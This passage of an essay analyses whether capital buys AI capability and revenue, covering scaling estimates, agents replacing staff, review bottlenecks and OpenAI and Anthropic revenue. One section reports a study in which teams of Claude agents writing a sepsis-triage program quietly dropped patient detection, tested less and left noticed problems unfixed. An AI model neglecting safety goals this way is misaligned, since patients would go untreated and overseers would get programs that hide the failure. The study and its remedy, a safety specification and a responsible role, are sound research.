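The index also gives a rough idea of how much extra thinking time helps. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models, which use more compute per answer. In Epoch AI's scores, GPT-5 Pro was only 0.3 points ahead of GPT-5, while GPT-5.5 Pro was 3 points ahead of GPT-5.5, or about eleven weeks of progress at the current rate. The uncertainty in each score is about as large as these gaps. The user also pays for the extra compute on every question, and *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) points out that Claude Fable 5.2, one of the two highest-scoring models, is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks.

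### How much comes from money and how much from better methods

Mertens and colleagues split the differences in exam scores into four parts: training compute, progress shared by the whole field, the developer's own methods, and factors specific to each model. At the frontier, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance. The training compute of the top model grew about 5,000-fold over the period, while shared progress was worth a factor of 7.5. Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the differences, and model-specific factors explained more.

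Variation within companies is the finding that least fits the idea that spending reliably buys capability. Among major developers' models, after adjusting for developer and release date, a model at the 10th percentile of compute efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th. Some of this variation is deliberate, since a company may tune a model for programming and not care about its exam results, but some comes from training runs that went better or worse than others. Compute at the frontier is also partly a proxy for other advantages, because the companies with the most chips tend to have the most experienced researchers and the most money for data.

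Chinchilla is an example of a better training method replacing spending. The re-estimated formula implies that DeepMind could have reached Gopher's loss with about half the compute by training a smaller model on more text. DeepMind had to train hundreds of other models to find this out, but it published the result, so others could make the same saving without repeating the experiments.

Better methods may favour rich companies. Earlier research estimated that AI developers needed 22,000 times less compute in 2023 than in 2012 to get the same result. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce that gain by removing modern improvements from small models one at a time. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a factor of ten. Most of the rest seemed to come from two changes that help more as models grow: the move from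 LSTMs, an older design, to transformers, the design behind today's language models, and a better split of compute between model size and data. In their experiments, a transformer was 8 times as efficient as an LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. Their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for frontier models are extrapolations. If the pattern holds, such changes help companies with large budgets most, because only they can train models big enough to get the full benefit.

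### Can compute stand in for researchers?

Casado's small team needs compute to yield enough capability, and it also needs chips to do some of the work that extra researchers would have done. Economists measure how easily one can replace the other with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising company will use σ% more compute per researcher. Compute and researchers are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. At zero, more of one is useless without more of the other.

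Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They were interested in whether AI systems could speed up AI research without more chips, but the same number matters for a small team with a lot of money. They assumed that research effort depends on compute K and researchers H as follows:

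Effort = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight on compute. The estimate of σ comes from how compute per researcher changed as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. It was 2.58, which means compute and researchers were strong substitutes, so the twenty people with $1 billion could make up for some of their small headcount by buying compute. With equal weights and a balanced starting point, a team that gets ten times the compute and hires nobody would have 4.6 times the research effort.

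But an experiment on a tiny model may reveal little about a huge one, so the number of experiments a company can run near the frontier may be what counts. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced K with research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run, and their estimate of σ became −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make researchers and frontier experiments near-perfect complements. In that case, once the rich team's twenty people have all the experiments they can handle, the team gains nothing from more compute unless it hires. It would also have to keep raising money to run the same number of near-frontier experiments, because if frontier models grow tenfold, a budget that used to pay for twenty pays for two.

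Both estimates come from the same 27 observations, one per company per year, and from a very rough measure of research compute. Whitfill and Wu had a press report that OpenAI spent one-third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, which, as they acknowledge, could make the second estimate badly wrong. Denain and Wu's later figures, in which final runs took only 10% to 23% of research and development compute, suggest that the true ratio may be closer to the reverse. (The press report may have counted more than final runs as training.)

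Later theoretical work does not settle the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that research tasks are complements and leaves shortages of experimental compute out of its model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists labour, experimental compute and data as separate bottlenecks. Anthropic's accounts are weak evidence that labour and compute are complements, since its other spending has grown about as fast as its spending on compute. Nobody yet knows how far a small team can get by buying chips instead of hiring, and the answer may well change with model size.

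### Expensive models that disappointed

Epoch AI's scores make it possible to compare some costly models with the best model available on the day they came out:

| Model | Developer | Released | ECI | Best at the time | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 139.7 | 142.7 | 3 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 137.6 | 142.7 | 5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | April 2025 | 133.0 | 144.6 | 12 |
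| Muse Spark | Meta | April 2026 | 152.6 | 158.6 | 6 |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines | July 2026 | 148.7 | 162.5 | 14 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 157.3 | 162.5 | 5 |

GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's attempt to go further with pretraining. It worked in a narrow sense, scoring 2 points above the trend for models without extended reasoning. It disappointed because reasoning models did better. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model released a month earlier, scored 4 points higher than GPT-4.5, as did Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released the same week. Mertens and colleagues also found GPT-4.5 relatively inefficient by OpenAI's standards. The spending improved capability by roughly as much as the scaling law predicted, but by then training models to reason gave more capability for the money.

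OpenAI still considered pretraining worthwhile. On the launch page for its later model, *GPT-6 Astra*, it credits years of research and large bets on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making models behave as intended). An expensive disappointment can therefore be one step in a successful programme, if the company can afford the next step.

Meta is one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips, yet its Llama 4 Maverick scored no higher than DeepSeek-V3, which a much smaller Chinese company had released more than three months before. The table omits Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model in the family, because Meta previewed it in April 2025, during training, but did not release it. Meta did use Behemoth to help train the smaller Llama 4 models. It then spent heavily on researchers, and a year later its Muse Spark was 6 points behind the frontier instead of 12. That was a real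 recovery, but Muse Spark 1.2 was still 7 points behind in August 2026. If money can buy a better team, the results seem to take more than a year to appear.

At Thinking Machines, the smaller version of Inkling scored slightly higher than the full one, though the difference is within the margin of error. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released one day later, scored almost 9 points more. Differences like these are hard to explain by budgets alone. The table leaves out every run that companies abandoned privately, so it probably makes spending look more reliable than it is.

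### Limits that money cannot quickly remove

Spending buys capability only if chips and the power to run them are available. Casado wrote in November 2025 that the industry had become so good at scaling with chips that electrical power was now the main limit. A year later, demand for chips still exceeded supply, according to Epoch AI. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, more slowly than Anthropic's or OpenAI's spending. Companies whose budgets grow faster than the supply must either take chips from other buyers or pay more for the same ones. Supply does respond to demand, and the computing power of the AI chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The shortage therefore mainly delays companies, but a year or two is a long time for a startup that has to show results before its next funding round.

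Data is a different kind of limit, which the Chinchilla formula can roughly estimate. A developer with ten times the compute wants about three times as much text, and one with a thousand times Chinchilla's compute wants about 44 trillion tokens. If the supply of text had stopped at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, nearly half of the reducible loss would remain however large the model became. Developers would have to make up the shortfall with synthetic data and data from paid experts.

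Some investors are betting that these shortages will last. Flapping Airplanes, a research company founded in late 2025, raised $1 billion in October 2026 to find ways to train AI with less data and compute (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). It has no product. One of its founders said getting 10% more out of each chip would be "tremendously economically valuable".

Tasks that are hard to check may be the hardest limit to overcome, because reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt and software can score a mathematics problem more easily than a research plan. Recent results fit this pattern. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), it averaged 65% on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects,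 and tied with Claude Fable 5.1 for the highest score. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the next generation in November, and no model met the standard that Epoch AI sets for employees. Models' strengths also differ among tasks with clear answers. Lee found GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but 3 points behind it in software engineering.

This affects how to read every benchmark-based trend, including the ECI. Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks tend to consist of tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train for the test. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) examined three benchmarks built from realistic paid work. They expect progress on these benchmarks to accompany real usefulness, but consider the tasks too self-contained to show that AI can take over a whole profession.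 Money has bought the most progress on tasks where software can check the answer, as Casado expected.

### Twice the budget or a hundred times

Researchers can forecast the loss of a larger training run, and sometimes the results of further reinforcement learning, provided that the recipe stays the same. They are much worse at forecasting which recipe will work best or which jobs the model will be able to do. General capability correlates strongly with compute when the differences in compute are large, but when they are smaller, the team matters more.

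Based on the estimates of Mertens and colleagues, a model that gets 50% on MMLU-Pro would gain roughly 6 points with twice the compute, 19 with ten times and 33 with a hundred times. The 41-fold spread in efficiency among models from the same developers is worth about 28 points. A company with a hundredth of its rival's compute will therefore almost always have the weaker model, but a company with twice as much cannot count on having the better one. Casado's premise is right about the cost of getting near the frontier. It is less useful for choosing among companies that have already spent that much, so an investor who gives twenty people $1 billion is still making a judgement about the team.

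## Buying work from AI agents instead of hiring

Even without training a model, a small team can spend a great deal on AI agents to do work that would otherwise need employees. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It writes code or a command, software runs it, and the model reads the result and chooses its next step. The team pays for every token the model reads or writes, and for the chips that run the agent's experiments.

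Agents deliver code or experimental results within hours or days, and a team can stop paying as soon as the work disappoints, whereas spending on training takes months to produce a model that may not turn out well. Companies that never train a model can also buy work from agents. In companies that do train models, agents can help design and supervise experiments, which came to $40 million a year for each person in the team of twenty.

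### What one person can direct

In October 2026 the startup Mirendil reported that one researcher had pretrained a programming model from scratch in three and a half months, for less than $10 million in computing costs. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026), that figure covers the use of AI agents, data processing, preliminary experiments and the final training run. The agents wrote more than 99% of the code, ran the experiments and diagnosed failures, while the researcher chose which ideas to pursue and which results to trust.

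Mirendil deliberately made the task harder. It started with an empty code repository and used general libraries such as PyTorch but no ready-made training framework, according to *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜. All the data was public, and none of it came from other models. The resulting model, Mirendil-Base, has between 100 billion and 500 billion parameters. 字母榜 says such a model usually takes a team of several dozen people or more, and hundreds at large companies. At $300,000 a year each, thirty engineers would have cost about $2.6 million over the same period, and a hundred about $8.8 million. The computing bill could therefore be at least as large as the saving in salaries. Not having to find, brief and coordinate thirty people may be worth more than the salaries saved.

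Mirendil-Base seems to be good at predicting code, the one thing Mirendil measured. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* (2026) reports that it had an average loss of 0.222 bits per byte on seven code repositories published after training. Kimi K3 did better, with 0.193, while three other large models scored between 0.242 and 0.247. But this was the company's own test, and predicting code is different from writing software that works. The comparison may also favour Mirendil-Base, because it specialises in code and two of its rivals had been through further training, which can make a model worse at plain prediction.

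Mirendil concludes that compute, data and the researcher's judgement will now limit AI development more than the supply of specialised staff, according to 杨 (2026), in *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队*. 字母榜 is more sceptical and thinks the barrier has hardly fallen. The two views are compatible. Mirendil's founders include people who led research teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so the company could draw on plenty of experience when choosing the researcher and the approach. The project is evidence that an expert can work with far fewer colleagues, but it provides little evidence about whether a newcomer could.

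Resolution, an AI alignment research organisation, used agents to translate a famous 1964 theorem in geometry into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. EconoTimes reports that the agents produced about 600,000 lines in a week, for an estimated $135,000 in tokens. A researcher intervened about 30 times. If that researcher earned $300,000 a year, or about $5,800 a week, the tokens cost more than twenty times the researcher's pay for the week. The $135,000 does not include the substantial reorganisation the code needed afterwards.

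Amazon's cloud division made even more changes when it used a large swarm of agents to write an emulator, a program that imitates Amazon's cloud services on a customer's own computer. The programmer Willison (2026) reports 29,684 commits, or saved changes to the code, in the first three weeks, about one a minute, day and night. This number is a better measure of activity than of usefulness, because a commit can be a single corrected line.

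Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean co-founded, wants agents to do research as well as programming. *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how they would propose an experiment, run it, study the result and try again, with thousands running at once. Dean reported about 5,000 improvement loops in the first three months, which is about 55 a day, or little more than one a day per employee. It is hard to judge whether that is impressive, because he doesn't say how big a loop is or how many found a real improvement. His claim of a tenfold gain in productivity per person is just as hard to assess.

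### How much agent work is worth buying

Agents that are cheaper than people for the first $1,000 of work may not be cheaper for the next $100,000. In July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, defined an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which a human with the same money would achieve the same improvement as the agent (METR, 2026). The agent is better value than the human only below that budget.

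METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors had already cut the time to about 86 seconds. METR interviewed two of them and estimated that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then let agents based on several models try to improve the record. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000.

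METR explains the limit by saying that an agent finds the improvements it is capable of finding, and a second run of the same agent finds few that the first one missed. A person can find some of the others. METR tested agents working alone, and stronger models have come out since July, so a person working with agents may be able to spend much more before further spending stops helping. People had also worked on the contest for years, which makes it harder than most of what a startup needs done.

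Chips for experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most of METR's runs, partly because the agents had four large machines available all the time and used them wastefully. Prime Intellect, an AI infrastructure company, ran agents based on 18 models on a similar speedrun, for up to eight days each on eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. At $2.50 per chip-hour, an eight-day run cost about $3,800 before tokens, compared with about $6,600 for eight days of a $300,000 salary. In Prime Intellect's previous experiments, the agents had struggled to come up with new ideas.

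Trials with human programmers have become harder to interpret. In early 2025 METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI tools than without. METR (2026) began a second trial that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but both results are statistically compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and others declined to take part.

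In a newer study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave everyone the same task and compared two models instead of comparing AI with no AI. Participants in the pilot had eight hours of their own time to make a training script run faster, and were scored on its running time. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup from changing the model.

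Most evidence from inside the leading developers comes from the developers themselves. Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had led staff to merge eight times as much code, while staff estimated that their productivity had risen about fourfold. METR has since had unusual access to the company to examine how much AI speeds up its research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to several interpretations anyway.

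### Whether Brooks's law applies to agents

Brooks's law has two causes, the time spent training newcomers and the time spent coordinating everyone. Agents greatly reduce the first. A new copy of an agent can read a project's files in minutes, without taking up a month of a veteran's time. Instead, the buyer pays for the tokens the agents read. In Resolution's project, the agents read more than 300 tokens for every one they wrote, probably because each agent has to keep rereading the code and its own earlier work.

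Coordination is harder to avoid. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, all running on the same model. In each team, a manager divided the job into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders, who could not message one another. The team therefore had eight working relationships instead of the 36 possible among nine workers, which avoids the rapid growth in communication that worried Brooks.

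One of the tasks was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The experiment therefore tested which goal the agents would sacrifice.

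The teams' programs missed more patients than the single agents' programs did. With Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five Claude models in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore cannot assume that a better model will make a better team, or that testing one agent will predict how a team of nine will behave.

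Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, the effect seen in bystanders who each expect someone else to help. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often, so they noticed fewer of the missed patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix the problem. These three differences statistically account for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task. The explanation is weaker for the news task, where the differences consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model. Another Claude model also classified the transcripts, and it was given the outcome of each run beforehand.

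Letting agents talk in a group chat improved the sepsis results for the two strongest models but did not help reliably overall. Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap either, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy gave a coder authority to change any file for safety reasons and had the manager write a safety specification before dividing the work. On the sepsis task, teams set up this way caught 32 percentage points more cases than ordinary teams, while a single agent caught 24 points more. On the news task, they came close to the single agent with every model except Opus 4.6. A similar arrangement, with an independent ethics lead, worked for teams writing consulting proposals.

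So part of Brooks's problem returns, because dividing a job creates gaps between the parts that nobody is responsible for. But this is easier to fix than in a human organisation, because it takes one extra role and one document. The study covers only Claude models and tests how teams handle conflicting goals. It does not measure whether adding more agents to a late project makes it later, as Brooks claimed about people.

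### Checking what the agents produce

People still have to decide whether to rely on agents' work, and the time this takes limits how much more a team can produce. Suppose a change to a program takes eight hours to write and two hours to review. Five people working 40 hours a week can finish 20 changes a week. If agents make writing ten times as fast, a person spends 48 minutes specifying and guiding each change. Review still takes two hours, so each change takes 2.8 hours and the team can finish about 71 a week, 3.6 times as many as before. Even if writing took no time, the team could finish at most five times as many. If writing takes 48 minutes but agents' code takes three hours to review instead of two, the team can finish only 2.6 times as many.

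METR (2026) gives a formula for the general case:

U = [β*g*^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

U is the factor by which a researcher's total output rises, β is the share of time that coding took before AI, and *g* is the speedup in coding. σ is again an elasticity of substitution, here between code and everything else the researcher produces. In the example, β is 0.8 and *g* is 10. If σ is 0, every change needs its full review and U is 3.6. If σ is 0.5, U is 4.9, and if σ is 2, U is 8.2. A high σ means that extra code can replace some of the other work, perhaps because the team can generate many versions and keep one that passes an automatic test. METR does not know the right value for AI research, so it calculates results for a range.

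Ordinary software companies look more like the low-σ case. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026 and compared those that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. Agents increased the lines of code firms added by 30%. The number of finished tasks and projects hardly rose, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and reviewers asked for revisions more often. Chen and Stratton found no sign that finished tasks had become larger or that firms had cut staff because of AI.

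Another study found a larger gain with a similar pattern. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI tools increased developers' coding activity by as much as 180%, but the number of projects by 50% and releases by 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. They expect AI to take over more of the later steps as it improves, which would ease the bottleneck.

These results limit how much a company should spend on tokens per engineer. If an engineer costs $300,000 a year and produces work worth that much, a 12% increase in finished work is worth $36,000. A 30% increase would justify spending $90,000, and doubling output would justify $300,000. Resolution spent $135,000 in a week on agents working with one researcher, which makes sense only if they did work that would otherwise have taken several people months. For a typical engineer at the firms in Chen and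 Stratton's sample, a token budget close to a salary would have lost money, but those firms mostly added agents to existing teams and procedures, and the data end before the strongest current models came out.

In the most striking cases above, software can do much of the checking. Lean rejects faulty proofs, a falling loss on unseen code shows that a training method is working, and Amazon can compare its emulator with the real services. Even in such cases, the last errors can be hard to fix. In the ProgramBench test, agents have to reproduce a program's behaviour from its documentation and a compiled copy. EconoTimes reports that Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 18.5% of the tasks in October and passed at least 95% of the checks on 70.5%. Without a complete set of checks, a person would have to find out which of those nearly correct programs were wrong, and where.

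### More spending per person, and cheaper first products

Agents let each person at a startup direct more spending, which supports Casado's claim that a small team can absorb a large sum. How much more depends on the work. A research company that can score its results automatically can keep many agents and thousands of chips busy, but a company whose product needs human judgement will run out of reviewers before it can use that many, and may have to hire more.

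AI agents may also reduce the amount a startup needs before it has a product. Ten engineers at $300,000 each cost $3 million a year. Two engineers who each spend $100,000 a year on agents cost $800,000, so if they can build the same first version, the founders can raise about a quarter as much. This is more plausible for a new product than for an established one, because a new product has little old code to break and no customers who depend on it. Cloud computing likewise shrank startups' first funding rounds, but did not reduce the total that the survivors raised.

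Making first products cheaper to build also increases the number of them. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that developers released more apps to the popular app stores after adopting AI tools, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match.

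## How capability becomes usage and revenue

A better model earns nothing until somebody pays to use it. The third premise is that people now start paying very quickly. The notes to Casado and Wang's interview with Latent Space describe revenue growth "measured in weeks, not years". OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures show very fast growth, but it comes in bursts, and its cause is harder to identify.

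### When a task becomes worth paying for

A customer buys an AI system's work when it costs less than the alternative, including the cost of checking it. Suppose a programming job takes an engineer four hours, or about $600 at $300,000 a year. The engineer lets an agent try first, spends an hour checking the result, and does the job by hand if the agent has failed. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the most it makes sense to pay for the attempt is:

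Highest price = $600 × *p* − $150

A model that improves from 10% to 25% is still worth nothing to this customer. At 40% the attempt is worth $90, and at 75% it is worth $300. Customers have many jobs of varying difficulty, so a whole market does not appear all at once, but thresholds like this can make sales rise suddenly even when benchmark scores improve steadily.

Customers also need a way to reach the model. ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users in August 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, so OpenAI can offer them a better model without finding new customers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where businesses already have accounts. A new company with twenty researchers has neither advantage, so even with an excellent model it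 may have to hire salespeople or give a partner a share of its sales.

Much of Anthropic's growth has come from existing customers. Its net revenue retention, which compares what customers spend now with what the same customers spent a year earlier, was about 900% in September 2026. If that figure compares a quarter's spending with the same quarter a year earlier, those customers brought in nearly 75% of third-quarter revenue. They were giving AI more work, and agents use far more tokens than chats do.

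### Compute as a cause of demand and as a ceiling on sales

Spending on compute can raise revenue in two ways. Training can produce a better model, which more people want. Inference capacity lets a company serve people who already want the model it has. In simplified form:

Revenue = price × the smaller of demand and capacity

Training a model takes months to raise demand, and does so only if the model turns out well. Adding inference chips raises revenue immediately, provided customers are already waiting. Casado's argument depends on the effect of training. If a company earns more only because it can serve more people, like an airline adding seats on a full route, its extra revenue is little evidence of whether money buys capability.

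*A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), by OpenAI's finance chief, provides the best-known evidence that compute and revenue are correlated. It measures compute by the electrical power the chips need, in gigawatts.

| OpenAI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 0.2 GW | 0.6 GW | about 1.9 GW |
| Run-rate revenue | $2 billion | $6 billion | over $20 billion |
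| Revenue per gigawatt | $10 billion | $10 billion | about $10.5 billion |

Friar describes the same cycle as Wang, and she firmly believes that OpenAI would have grown faster with more compute.

Other explanations fit Friar's figures equally well. OpenAI has to commit to computing capacity years in advance, so it presumably orders roughly what it expects to need. If its sales forecasts are accurate, compute and revenue will rise together even if the extra chips do nothing to attract customers. Enthusiastic investors could also drive both by paying for chips and for the marketing and free use that bring in subscribers. With only three observations, any two quantities that triple every year will match. The gigawatts also include chips for research as well as for customers, so the series cannot separate their effects. Friar writes that capacity sometimes runs ahead of usage and sometimes falls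 behind, so capacity limits sales only some of the time.

A better test would be a case where a large delivery of chips came late for reasons unrelated to demand, such as a construction delay, but Friar doesn't give one. If sales stalled until the chips arrived and then jumped, capacity would have been what limited them.

Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was nearly 15 times what it had been a year earlier, while its spending on compute was four times as high, according to *AI: Anthropic's S-1* (Parekh, 2026). In the next quarter, compute spending rose by 78% and revenue by only 47%. Spending is an imperfect measure of capacity, because prices change and each generation of models can be cheaper to run, but revenue clearly doesn't follow compute in any fixed proportion.

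Compute supply does set a limit, though. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which it said cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It would have had no reason to pay that premium if it had spare chips.

### Growth in bursts

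Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it was $16.3 billion. The quarterly figures, some of which follow by subtraction from the totals in Anthropic's filings, show how uneven this growth was:

| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on previous quarter | OpenAI's revenue | Growth on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
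| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | | | |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | 109% | | |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | 76% | | |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | 48% | | |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% | $5.7 billion | |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% | $6.7 billion | 18% |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% | $10 billion | 49% |

Early reports put Anthropic's third-quarter growth at 45%, and the company's amended filing raised the figure to 47%. This was a sharp slowdown from 144%, but growth had slowed to about the same rate at the end of 2025 and then picked up again.

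The summer slowdown was probably worse than the quarterly totals suggest, because they average over three months and include growth from late in the second quarter. Sacra puts Anthropic's run-rate revenue at $65 billion in July. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) calculates that it was about $71 billion at the end of September, a rise of 9% in two or three months. It then rose 14% in October alone, to $81 billion.

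Mowshowitz attributes the weak quarter mainly to competition. He says users disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models, problems with data retention held back its Fable model, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that usage dips in the summer. Price cuts and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Growth would have been 52% without them, so they explain only a small part of the slowdown.

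If Mowshowitz is right, revenue depends on how good a model is compared with its rivals. Sacra observes that many companies use both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and move work between them as new releases change which is better for a given task. A company can then gain customers within weeks of releasing a better model, as Wang's cycle requires, and lose them just as fast when a competitor does the same.

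Sacra estimates that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $36 million in 2021 and $200 million in 2022, before ChatGPT took it to $2 billion in 2023. It reached $40 billion in July 2026, and businesses now account for more than half of revenue. Growth then seems to have stopped for a while. The Wall Street Journal reported that run-rate revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly unchanged in two months, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. In those two months OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the two highest-scoring models in the world. In at least this case, a better model did not bring more revenue within weeks, but two months is a short time, and usage can rise while revenue stays flat if a company cuts its prices.

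### Coding tools as the clearest case

The link between capability and revenue is easiest to see in programming. In February 2025, Anthropic launched the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code, an agent that reads, changes and tests a company's code. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $1 billion in December 2024. By July 2025 it was $4 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*.

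The larger jump in revenue came a few months later, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model for programming, in November 2025. Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, gives run-rate revenue of $9 billion at the end of that year, $14 billion in February 2026, $30 billion in April and $47 billion in late May. Claude Code had passed $2.5 billion by February, or about 18% of the total. Coding's share would be larger if it included sales to companies that build coding tools on Anthropic's models, but the filings do not separate those sales.

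The timing fits the threshold story well, but Anthropic also lowered the price of its top model when it released Opus 4.5. Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a summary of an interview with Anthropic's finance chief Krishna Rao, describes this as a deliberate use of the Jevons paradox, in which a lower price increases use so much that total spending rises. In the example of the four-hour job, a lower price and a higher success rate both make more jobs worth handing over, so we can't separate their effects using sales figures alone. Agents also bring in more revenue per user simply because they use more tokens.

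OpenAI offers a partial comparison. It launched coding agents in April and May 2025, a few months after Claude Code. In the second quarter of 2026 its revenue grew by 18%, while Anthropic's grew by 144%. A general rise in demand for coding agents should have helped both companies, so something specific to Anthropic, such as its model or product, probably explains much of the difference. OpenAI's coding and work products reached 20 million weekly users by August, and in the third quarter the two companies grew at almost the same rate.

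In coding, a capability gain seems to have produced tens of billions of dollars in annual sales within about two quarters. Coding was an unusually favourable case because programmers try new tools readily, can check the result by running it, and are expensive to employ. It is also unclear how much buyers have gained, since Chen and Stratton found that agents increased firms' code output by 30% but barely increased the amount of work they finished. Customers who were paying in the hope of larger gains might cut back.

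### What the revenue figures count

Anthropic's annual revenue could be any of four numbers:

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $4.6 billion |
| Revenue in the twelve months to September 2026 | $35.3 billion |
| Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four | $67.8 billion |
| Run-rate revenue at the end of October 2026 | $81 billion |

Anthropic calculates the last figure by multiplying the previous 28 days of usage charges by 13 and adding a month of subscription fees multiplied by 12. Usage made up 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If the mix was similar in October, a month with 10% more usage than normal would add about $6 billion to the run rate, more than the company's revenue in 2025. Anthropic warns in its filing that the measure is not a forecast, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

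A large gap between run-rate and actual revenue is normal for a fast-growing company. OpenAI's revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, compared with the $20 billion or more that Friar reported for the end of the year. If revenue grows steadily by a factor of *G* over a year, the ratio of the final run rate to the year's revenue is:

Ratio = ln *G* ÷ (1 − 1/*G*)

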